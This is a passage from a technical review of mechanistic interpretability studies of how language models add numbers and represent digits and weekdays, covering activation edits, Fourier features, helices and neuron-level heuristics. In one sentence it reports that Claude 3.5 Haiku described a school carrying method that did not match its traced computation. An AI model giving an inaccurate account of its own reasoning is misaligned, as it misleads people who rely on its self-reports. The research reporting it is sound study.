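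Baeumel and colleagues also copied the units set from problems with a carry. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the first problem and 347 + 415 = 762 as the second, the units digits of the second add up to 12. Copying the units set should therefore give 582 if the set also contains the carry, and 572 if it doesn't. The result 572 gained much more probability, so the model must pass the carry to the tens place by some other route. Representing digits on a circle also loses the carry, because 2 and 12 fall on the same point.

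Among the highest-scoring neurons, one in the units set responds to whether the result is even, and one in the hundreds set responds to results from 900 to 999. The even-number neuron shows that Llama 3 handles parity at least partly separately during addition, as the explanation of the near misses requires. But this neuron is in layer 19 and responds to results, while the flip changed an input in layer 3.

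### Swapping one answer digit for another

Copying neurons requires a second problem with the right digit. A direction for each digit would be more convenient, because an experimenter could subtract one and add another, as Gould and colleagues did in Pythia. Yan's *Addition in Four Movements* found that probes can read the answer's digits almost perfectly from the deeper layers of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. Yan (2026) then edited those digits in the base model in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*.

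The experiments use prompts such as "Calculate: 198+225 = ", with three-digit answers that Llama 3 writes as one token. Yan first found where the model holds the answer. Copying the last position's vector from another problem had no effect up to layer 16, but from layer 17 onwards it always produced the other problem's answer. Copying the vectors at all the other positions showed the opposite pattern. Removing attention from layers 17 to 32 reduced accuracy to about zero, while removing it from layers 18 to 32 kept accuracy above 99.9%. So from about layer 17 onwards, the last position contains all the information needed for the answer, and information arriving from the original numbers does not counteract an edit there.

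To get a direction for a tens digit of 5, Yan considered only answers with the same hundreds digit, say 4. The direction u(5 | 4) is the average vector for answers from 450 to 459, minus the average for the other answers in the 400s, scaled to length 1. To change 423 into 453, the edit is

h′ = h − β·u(2 | 4) + α·u(5 | 4)

Yan chose the strengths α and β using a small set of edits in each layer and then kept them fixed. The edit succeeds only if the model outputs exactly 453.

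Yan plots the success rates without listing them. The edit worked when the directions came from answers with the same hundreds digit as the answer being changed. When Yan learned the directions from answers in, for example, the 700s and applied them to 423, the success rate collapsed. Directions for the units digit also failed when the tens digit changed. The failures were worse for larger changes of digit.

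This limits what "a direction for the digit 5" can mean in these layers. The number edits in Pythia could not have shown it, because the published success rate covers only numbers from 20 to 29, which all have the same tens digit.

Yan measured how far the directions move by comparing the same digit sum in different contexts. In the first two results columns below, each direction represents a sum of the two units digits, from 0 to 18, and the context is the tens digit before any carry. In the last two columns, each direction represents a sum of the two tens digits, and the context is the hundreds digit before any carry.

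| Layer | Units sum, cosine | Units sum after rotation | Tens sum, cosine | Tens sum after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

In layer 17, the direction for a given sum of units digits is nearly the same in every context. By layer 28, the directions differ more, with an average cosine of 0.41 (an angle of about 66°). One likely reason is that Llama 3 has a separate output token for every number up to 999. Changing 423 into 453 means lowering the score of one token and raising that of another. Changing 723 into 753 involves two different tokens, so the two changes need not be parallel. The closer a layer is to the output, the more its vectors have to match particular tokens.

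The columns labelled "after rotation" show the cosine after Yan aligned the directions. To align them, Yan writes all the directions from each of two contexts as coordinates in a small subspace, then finds the rotation or reflection that brings the first set as close as possible to the second. Applying this rotation to directions from the wrong context restored most of the lost success. Neither a random rotation nor one learned for a different context did so.

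The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yan fits the rotation to the target context's own directions, including the ones needed for the edit. After a fit with a cosine of 0.99, a rotated direction is almost identical to the one learned in the target context, so it should work almost as well. A good fit means that the digits are at the same angles to one another in each context. This would also be true if every context had its own unrelated set of ten evenly spaced directions, since any such set can be rotated onto any other. Fitting the rotation to eight digits and then using it to edit the other two would be a more convincing test.

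Yan also learned the directions from one wording of the prompt and tried them on three others. The results were close to the original on two of them and much worse on the third.

### Rotations that carry over to new numbers

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested such rotations more strictly in *Beyond the Readout*, using a different model, Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google that accepts both text and images. They gave it additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, either as text or as a picture of the same expression. They used distributed alignment search to find a 22-dimensional subspace for each of these four kinds of problem, in layer 43 of 48 at the last position before the answer. Swapping the values in these dimensions between two problems made the model write the other problem's complete answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

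Circles control the answer much better in some models than in others, so this experiment did not use them. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along Fourier directions made the intended number the top prediction 52% of the time. In Gemma 4, the same method worked about 5% of the time, which is near chance. The eleven most Fourier-like directions in Llama 3.1's learned subspace recovered about 84% of the whole subspace's effect, compared with 23% for Gemma 4.

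Juan and colleagues used subspaces learned from text on images with the same operation, and vice versa. On average, these subspaces had 53% of the effect of those learned for the format being tested. Fitting a rotation and a single scaling factor raised this to 91% on expressions left out of the fit.

They also left out entire numbers. In a 13-dimensional part of the subspace, they fitted the rotation between two kinds of problem on 80 of the 100 possible answers, then used it to predict where the other 20 should be. The prediction was closest to the right number 75.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random subspaces of the same size and 5% by chance. These rotations therefore contain information about numbers they were not fitted to, which Yan's experiment could not show. But this test only compares positions and does not change any of the model's answers. It also concerns differences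 between text and images or between addition and subtraction, not a change in the neighbouring digit.

Juan and colleagues then looked for a general way to add 1. Using only text additions, they fitted a single rotation that moves each number's vector towards that of the next number. On numbers left out of the fit, the rotated vector was closest to that of the correct successor in 65% to 70% of cases across all four kinds of problem. When they used the rotation to edit the model's vectors, the model gave the complete correct answer only 9.5% of the time, so the rotation is evidently much better at predicting the next number's vector than at making the model output that number.

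### Setting the tens digit now and the units digit next

Gemma 4 writes 52 as a 5 followed by a 2, so at the point of the edit it is about to produce only the tens digit. Juan and colleagues used this to split their 22-dimensional subspace in two. Each of the ten digit tokens has a vector in the unembedding matrix, and the differences among these vectors span nine dimensions. They rotated the subspace so that nine directions overlap with these differences and the other 13 are perpendicular to all of them. A change along the 13 directions cannot directly favour one digit over another, although later layers may convert it into one that does.

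When Juan and colleagues edited only the nine-dimensional part, using another problem whose answer had a different first digit, the model gave the other answer's first digit an average probability of 94.7%. When they edited only the 13-dimensional part, the probability was 14.0%. The 13 dimensions still distinguish the numbers, so the researchers tested whether those dimensions influence the next digit.

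They combined parts from two problems whose answers had the same tens digit, such as 52 and 57. When both parts came from the problem with the answer 52, the model wrote 52 in 79.9% of cases. When the nine dimensions came from 52 and the 13 from 57, it wrote 57 in 69.2% of cases and 52 in only 3.7%. The edit usually changed the second digit but barely affected the first, whose probability was 0.963 without the mismatch and 0.965 with it.

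To trace the effect, Juan and colleagues made the same kind of edit, supplied the shared first digit themselves, and let the model continue without further changes. The units digit of the second number was the top prediction in 77.6% of cases. The edit could reach this step only through the keys and values that attention layers store for earlier positions. At the new position, the edit had almost no effect on the digit scores in layer 44, but by layer 45 it pushed them in much the same direction as a natural change from 52 to 57 would.

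A harder version uses two numbers that differ in both digits, such as 52 and 67. Combining the nine dimensions from 52 with the 13 dimensions from 67 should give 57, which is not the answer to either problem.

| Nine dimensions from | 13 dimensions from | Model writes 52 | Model writes 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 74.5% | 1.7% |
| 52 | 67 | 4.7% | 51.6% |
| 52 | Unedited | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Unedited | 67 | 4.4% | 1.2% |

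The mixture appears about two-thirds as often as 52 does when both parts come from the same problem. Most of the shortfall comes from the units digit, which followed the 13-dimensional part in 57.7% of cases, while the tens digit followed the nine-dimensional part in 83.9%. When the 13 dimensions came from an unrelated number, the model combined the 5 with that number's units digit 49.1% of the time. This is good evidence that the two parts control different digits, because the edit produces a number that neither problem contained.

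Juan and colleagues found the same delayed effect in a second multimodal model, Ministral 3 14B, but swapping the whole learned subspace in that model produced the intended answer in only 30% to 40% of cases.

They describe the 13-dimensional part as a store for the complete answer, but with two-digit answers it only has to supply one more digit. Baeumel and colleagues found signs that Gemma 2 9B, an older model that also writes one digit at a time, does not compute far ahead. Just before the model wrote the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer, they found a large set of neurons for the hundreds digit, a set for the tens digit that shrank sharply after a few layers, and none for the units digit. Repeating the swap with three-digit answers would show whether Gemma 4 has the last digit ready before it writes the first.

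## How models add two numbers with periodic features

Changing the tens digit of an answer can show where a model holds that digit, but not how it computed it. If numbers are points on a circle, adding them means rotating one point by the angle of the other. A network has to do this with matrices and simple nonlinear units. Researchers first explained how small transformers trained only on modular addition can do this, then looked for the same steps in language models.

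### Clocks and pizzas

In modular addition, the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number. A clock does this with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer trained on such a task puts the numbers on circles and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the clock algorithm. It relies on two identities:

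cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

Take the last digit of 7 + 8. On a circle of period 10, 7 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 8 is at (0.31, −0.95), so the identities give

cosine: (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95) = −0.10 − 0.90 = −1

sine: (−0.95)(0.31) + (−0.31)(−0.95) = 0

The point (−1, 0) represents 5, the last digit of 15. The network then sets the logit for each candidate answer c to the cosine of the angle between this point and the point for c. The logit is 1 for 5, 0.81 for 4 and 6, and −1 for 0.

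Every term in the identities multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A fixed matrix only adds up weighted inputs, so it cannot compute these products, but an attention head can because its attention weights depend on the input and multiply its input vectors.

Zhong and colleagues trained two networks on addition mod 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. The constant-attention network could only add the two numbers' vectors before passing them to its ReLU units. Both networks learned circles, but the constant-attention network used them differently, in an algorithm the researchers call the pizza algorithm.

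This method starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points. On the period-10 circle, the midpoint of 7 and 8 is (0, −0.95), that of 6 and 9 is (0, −0.59), and that of 2 and 3 is (0, 0.95). All three sums end in 5, and their midpoints lie on the vertical line through the centre. Each last digit has its own line, and these lines divide the disc into slices like a pizza. The network must find which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. Finding the pair requires absolute values instead of products, and ReLU units can compute absolute values easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

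The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 0 and 5 and of 1 and 6 are both at the centre, although the sums end in 5 and 7. The formulas for the logits show the same weakness. If w is the angle for one unit, they are

clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )

pizza: |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| · cos( w(a + b − c) )

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite points on a circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different step sizes, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with constant attention, it was 32.8% accurate, compared with 91.4% when they kept three. The network with ordinary attention was 100% accurate with three.

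With only one circle left, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Both networks had started from the same kind of circle, so finding a circle, and even showing by editing it that the network uses it, isn't enough to determine how the network adds. Zhong and colleagues also found that networks could switch sharply from one algorithm to the other as their width or attention strength changed.

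### Slow waves for size, fast waves for the last digit

To add two numbers, a model needs the size of the answer as well as its last digit, because ordinary addition, unlike addition mod 10, does not wrap around. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied how a language model combines the two in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It got 99.7% of the test questions right.

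They multiplied each layer's output by the unembedding matrix and plotted the resulting scores for the numbers from 0 to 520. Some layers raised the scores of every number near the right answer, 108. Others raised the scores of every number with the right remainder. For example, one MLP layer raised the scores of all even numbers. A Fourier transform split these curves into slow waves, with periods longer than about 10, and fast waves, where periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out.

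The model needs waves with both long and short periods. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is less than 0.01% lower at 109, so a little noise would hide the difference, whereas a wave of period 2 that peaks at 108 is at its lowest point at 109. But waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 each have the same value at 108 and 118, so the model can't use them to distinguish those two numbers.

Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either the slow waves or the fast ones. They replaced each attention or MLP output with the nearest vector that contributes none of those waves to the numbers' scores. The table shows the accuracy after filtering.

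| Filtered outputs | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves from the MLP layers, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without fast waves from the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly determine its last digit.

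The last row of the table suggests that the roles of the attention and MLP layers overlap. Removing fast waves from the MLP layers lowers accuracy by under 2 percentage points when the attention layers still have theirs, but by 51 points when they don't, so the MLP layers must be able to supply much of the information about the last digit. Similarly, removing the attention layers' slow waves matters little unless the MLP layers' slow waves are removed too.

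Pretraining made a large difference. GPT-2 XL trained on the addition task from random weights reached 94.4% accuracy, but it developed no fast waves and its answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, reached only 54.0% from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. Those embeddings contain the periodic features along with everything else the pretrained model had learned about numbers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of periodicity.

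### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them. When adding pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J 6B got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

They propose that the residual stream at the token for a number a has the form

h(a) ≈ C · [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 ]

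where the bracket is a list of nine values and C is a matrix with one column for each. With a single period, this describes an ordinary helix, which goes around once every T numbers while rising steadily. With four periods, four circles share one line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalized helix.

They chose periods 2, 5 and 10 from spikes in the Fourier transform of GPT-J's number vectors, and 100 partly because people count in base ten. The spectrum alone is weak evidence, since the spike at period 2 appears when they analyze the numbers from 0 to 359 but disappears when they include one more number.

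To fit C, they first reduced each layer's vectors to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. They then used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts the reduced vectors from the nine values, and converted that matrix back to the model's full space.

The causal test is a form of activation patching. While the model runs on 12 + 59, the experimenter replaces the vector for 12 with the vector that the helix formula predicts for 36, then measures how much the logit of 95, the answer to 36 + 59, rises. If the formula captures everything the model needs for the sum, the logit should rise as much as it does with the real vector for 36.

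Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with three alternatives. PCA keeps the real vector's coordinates along the nine directions of greatest variation. The circle fit omits the helix's linear term, and the polynomial fit uses powers of a up to the ninth. They also tried five other tasks. The table gives the average rise in the right answer's logit in GPT-J with the real vector, then the rise with each substitute as a percentage of that. All figures are for each method's best layer.

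| Task | Logit rise with real vector | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 7.86 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

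For addition, the helix clearly outperformed PCA, even though PCA keeps the real coordinates and the helix predicts them from a formula. The helix also outperformed PCA on numbers left out of the fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Removing the helix's dimensions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

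Removing the line does little harm, but the model may still use information about size. The circle of period 100 goes around only once between 0 and 99, so it already separates small numbers from large ones.

The helix does worse than PCA on division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on the equation. The division result makes sense, because dividing by 5 and rounding down depends mostly on the number's size, and the polynomial does as well as the helix there. The equation result is more surprising, because the model only has to repeat a, yet the helix achieves 68% of the real vector's effect. The vector must therefore contain information about the number that the helix does not capture. We learn little from the mod 2 task, because a ninth-degree polynomial achieves most of the effect even though it cannot follow the alternation between odd and even numbers from 0 to 99, so much of the rise must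 come from something other than parity.

### Four steps in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLP layers from 14 to 18, with help from a few heads, turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLP layers from 19 to 27 and a few heads convert that helix into logits.

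The best evidence for the third step is that a nine-value helix for a + b describes the last token's vector well enough to produce the right answer. In some layers, it works better than a PCA fit with 27 dimensions. The attention heads also have the expected roles. Twenty of the 448 heads account for about 84% of the heads' combined effect. Of these, eleven mainly pass on a and b, five pass on the sum, and four do both.

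Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined individual neurons in GPT-J's MLP layers. When they kept about 1% of the neurons and replaced the rest with their averages, the model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. The inputs to the neurons they kept rise and fall with a, b and a + b, most often with the helix's four periods. When they replaced these inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

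They call the whole process the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the multiplication that the clock requires. Finding a helix for a + b does not show that the model uses the clock, because the pizza algorithm also produces the cosine and sine of the sum on the way to its answer, scaled by a factor that depends on a − b. Checking whether the helix for the sum gets weaker when a and b are on opposite sides of a circle could distinguish the two algorithms.

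The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where a helix for a + b explains less of the answer than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this may be because Llama has gated MLP layers, which multiply two transformed versions of their input together. This explanation is not obvious, since the clock identities need multiplication. Feucht and colleagues have since traced addition in Llama 3.1 to a set of 28 neurons.

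When GPT-J gives a wrong sum, its answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last step. GPT-J's final logits have a strong period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer have logits close to its own, and a slight downward slope in the logits makes the lower one more likely. A failure to carry doesn't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, because sums that need a carry were no more common among them than among the other mistakes.

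GPT-J's number line is too imprecise for accurate addition on its own. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the model's vectors for 0 to 99 and added numbers along it. The line had an R² of 0.997, but this method gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. An R² of 0.997 over this range corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, while picking the right whole number requires an error below 0.5. Circles help because neighbouring digits are much further apart on a circle than on the line.

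### A bag of heuristics

Four months before the helix paper, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) described some of the same models very differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers. In their account, many neurons each apply a narrow rule and slightly raise the logits of the answers that fit it.

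One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a single operand, such as an even first number, and often pass information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers. For 226 − 68, several such rules each add a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the top answer.

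Llama 3 8B could still answer correctly when Nikankin and colleagues kept only the most important neurons, about 200 per layer (1.5%), and replaced the others with their average activations. They then compared each important neuron's behavior with a list of rules they had drawn up from examples. They counted a match when the neuron's most activating prompts and the prompts covered by the rule overlapped by more than 60%. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons in layers 16 to 31 matched at least one rule.

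To test whether the rules matter, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts the rule covered, and by less on other prompts. In a second experiment, they removed only neurons whose rules applied to a given prompt. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. These are good tests because they use the rules to predict which prompts the model will get wrong more often.

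However, the 60% threshold is lenient, because a neuron can meet it by following a rule on most prompts and still do something else on the rest. A researcher who starts with a list of simple rules will also describe neurons in terms of those rules. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories reflect human judgement.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They trained a large set of sparse features to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers, much as a sparse autoencoder reproduces an activation. They then mapped how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer.

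The model adds the numbers along two main paths in parallel. In the first, features for the rough size of the operands activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for adding two numbers with those endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The researchers call the features that combine two operands lookup table features because they act like entries in an addition table.

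Combining the paths gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This gets the tens digit right without a separate carry. If the size estimate were off by more than 5, the answer would be wrong by 10, which is the error GPT-J makes most often. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match what they had traced.

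They tested the two paths by reversing the sign of selected features:

- Suppressing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9.
- Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same logic would predict 92, from 6 + 6. The neat explanation of the 98 may therefore be partly luck.
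- Suppressing the lookup features for 6 + 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about 5.
- Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the rest of that path and left the last-digit path alone.

The same lookup features were active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a list of academic citations, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Gould and colleagues made a similar edit in Pythia, but this one changed the whole model's prediction. It is a single example, and the researchers published no success rate for such swaps.

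The researchers also explain why the model needs lookup features. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and activates if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a neuron reads separate features for each operand and activates for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, its totals for these two problems equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same operands are involved. At least one of those must therefore also activate it, even though neither sum is 5. Since a neuron can't, in general, detect a particular sum directly from separate operand features, the model has to combine the operands in an intermediate step. The clock solves the same problem by multiplying coordinates, and the pizza by taking absolute values.

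### How far the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues argue that Fourier features give only a partial view of how models do arithmetic. Much of this disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. Any rule about the last digit, such as "the result ends in 5", can be written as a sum of waves. A rule for results between 150 and 180 can be approximated with waves that have longer periods. The Fourier analysis of GPT-2 XL, the helix, the rules and the two paths in Haiku all combine an estimate of size with information about remainders.

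The accounts also agree about why models fail. Nikankin and colleagues found that when the model answered wrongly, the matching neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer. These prompts had more matching neurons than the prompts the model got right, although the researchers had expected wrong answers to come from prompts with too few matching rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise place GPT-J's errors in the final conversion to logits.

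Some of the conflict between these accounts is real. The Anthropic researchers found important features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 950 to 959, and a few waves cannot describe the sharp edges of these ranges well. The accounts also differ about whether a model forms a single representation of the sum that all later layers use, as the helix account proposes, or many rules act on the logits independently. Switching off individual rules cannot settle this, because neurons that respond to different parts of a shared helix would also look like separate rules. Rotating the helix for a + b by a chosen amount would be a better test. If later layers use it to produce the answer, the answer should change by the same amount for every pair of numbers.

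Models may not all use periodic features in the same way. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that when Qwen3.5-2B gets the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit has the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random wrong digits. This suggests that the model handles parity separately from the digit, as it could if it had a period-2 feature. In Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B, the rate was close to chance, but these models also made many more mistakes, which may have hidden the pattern. Bolton and colleagues studied only the answers, not the activations.

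### When the last digit of the sum is missing

A model that adds with periodic features should have the last digit of the sum in its activations before it answers. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to add numbers with up to 15 digits, then looked for that digit. They trained a circular probe for each remainder on the vector at the position where the answer begins, using pairs of numbers from 0 to 999.

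They trained a second version of the model that adds Fourier features of each number to its token embeddings. Its training rewards hidden states that encode digits, carries and size.

| Probe target | Chance | Ordinary fine-tuning | With extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| a mod 10 | 10% | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| b mod 10 | 10% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| (a + b) mod 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 100.0% |
| (a + b) mod 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 95.8% |
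| (a + b) mod 10 | 10% | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| (a + b) mod 100 | 1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, a probe can easily read the last digits of both operands, but its accuracy on the last digit of the sum is barely above chance. This is odd because the model gets 94.4% of sums right within its training range. A sum below 1,000 is a single token, so the model needs the last digit by the time it chooses that token. The probe may fail because the model computes the digit after the point that the probe reads, or stores it in a form that the probe cannot detect.

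The extra help makes the last digit of the sum readable, but it does not produce a rule that works for numbers of every length.

| Length of the numbers | Ordinary fine-tuning | With extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 digits | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 16 or 17 digits | 0.1% | 26.7% |
| 18 or 19 digits | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Barman and colleagues conclude only that better access to numerical information is not enough for the model to add longer numbers. Their probes cannot fully distinguish a failure to represent longer numbers from a failure to apply the addition procedure to them.

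Part of the explanation may be that the last digit gives the model only one column of a long sum, and it still has to line up the others. In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B position signals that help it line up the digit columns but contain no information about how to add or carry. They trained it on numbers of up to 20 digits and tested it on numbers with 23 or 24. It got 34.2% of these sums right, while a version with the added number features got 10.4% and the ordinary version got none.

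## The circle of weekdays and what happens when a model is steered along it

Editing the mod-10 features in Pythia-1.4B had little effect on weekdays. Other models arrange the seven days around a circle. Engels and colleagues found this circle in 2024, along with one for the months, and changed models' answers by moving an activation to a different point on it. Two studies from 2026 examine the points between the days and reach different conclusions about whether a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday represents anything in the model.

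### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues took sparse autoencoder dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B and grouped similar directions together, without searching for weekdays. In GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 groups. They then rebuilt the model's activations using only one group at a time and plotted the result along its main axes of variation.

One group in GPT-2 showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral, the researchers found the days and months again, but no other clear circles among the roughly 2,000 groups they inspected. The circle usually appears in the second and third axes. The first axis measures how strongly the group is active, which sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

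Two statistical tests support treating these circles as two-dimensional features. The first looks for a straight line that passes close to as many activations as possible. If the days were equally common and each had its own direction, at right angles to the others, six of the seven would be at zero along Monday's direction, and a narrow band around zero would contain 86% of the activations. When the seven days are instead evenly spaced around a circle, a line can pass through at most two of them, or 29% of the activations. The second test measures how much information one coordinate gives about the other, and takes the lowest value over 1,000 rotations of the axes. This value would be zero if the coordinates were independent at some rotation, but for a circle it is always above zero.

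When Engels and colleagues combined the tests into a ranking of the 1,000 GPT-2 groups, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They could not tell whether other high-ranking groups represent something they had failed to recognise.

### Writing a different day into the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many answers each model got right, counting the highest-scoring day or month as its answer.

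| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. GPT-2 has both circles but can't do the task, so having a circle is not enough to do it.

The researchers edited Mistral and Llama at the token for the starting day. They reduced the activations there to their five main axes and fitted a circular probe, with 51.4° between neighbouring days. If m is the average activation over all prompts, B is the matrix that reads the two circle coordinates, and A is the matrix that writes them back, the edited activation is

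h′ = m + A·( circle(new day) − B·m )

To replace Monday with Thursday, the edit moves the activation to Thursday's ideal position on the circle and sets the rest of the activation to its average. It uses no activation from a prompt about Thursday.

They scored each edit by subtracting the logit of the answer for the new day from that of the original answer, so a negative score means the new answer has the higher logit. In early layers, the edit had almost the same effect as copying the whole vector from a prompt with the new day. The edit usually did better than copying all five main axes. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.58.

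The plane from the autoencoder's weekday group gave a slightly weaker −2.01 at the same layer, but it worked better when the researchers moved both layer-8 probes to layer 6, where it gave −2.32 and the fitted plane gave 0.03. The fitted probe had probably picked up details specific to layer 8. All the edits lose their effect around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the final position.

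These results show that the circle is enough to determine which day later layers use. Because the edit averages out other traces of the original day, the results don't show that the circle would override them. Levy and Geva left the rest of the vector in place when they flipped a digit in Llama 3, and their edits hit the exact target at most 15% of the time. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but averaging may explain part of the better result for weekdays. How the model uses the starting day is a separate question, since Feucht and colleagues found no weekday circle at the position and layer where Llama 3.1 does the addition.

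Engels and colleagues also steered the model to points off the circle, from its centre out to twice its radius. In layer 5 of Mistral, the angle determined the model's top answer. Their map of the results records only that answer, so it can't show whether the model shifts gradually or abruptly from one day to the next.

Some of their other plots suggest that the space between days is meaningful. In layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on" a given day shifts the activation towards the previous day, and "very late on" shifts it towards the next. In Mistral's autoencoder groups for days and months, "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" falls between December and January.

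### A curve through seven averages

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B through the space between those for different days. They asked the model questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation in layer 28 of 32, at the last position before the answer. Their circle therefore represents the answer, while the circle that Engels and colleagues edited represents the day in the question.

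There are 49 questions, seven for each answer. The researchers averaged the activations for each answer, which gave seven points, and fitted a closed curve exactly through them. The curve is a periodic cubic spline, made of cubic pieces that join smoothly, and it lies in the space spanned by the 64 main axes of the activations. A representation manifold is a curve or surface on which the values of a concept lie in order.

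They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. The distance between two outputs p and q is

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that share no probability. If the model is nearly certain of each answer, the output for Monday is almost as far from the one for Tuesday as from the one for Thursday. Following the curve through Tuesday and Wednesday and adding up the small distances on the way recovers the difference between one step and three.

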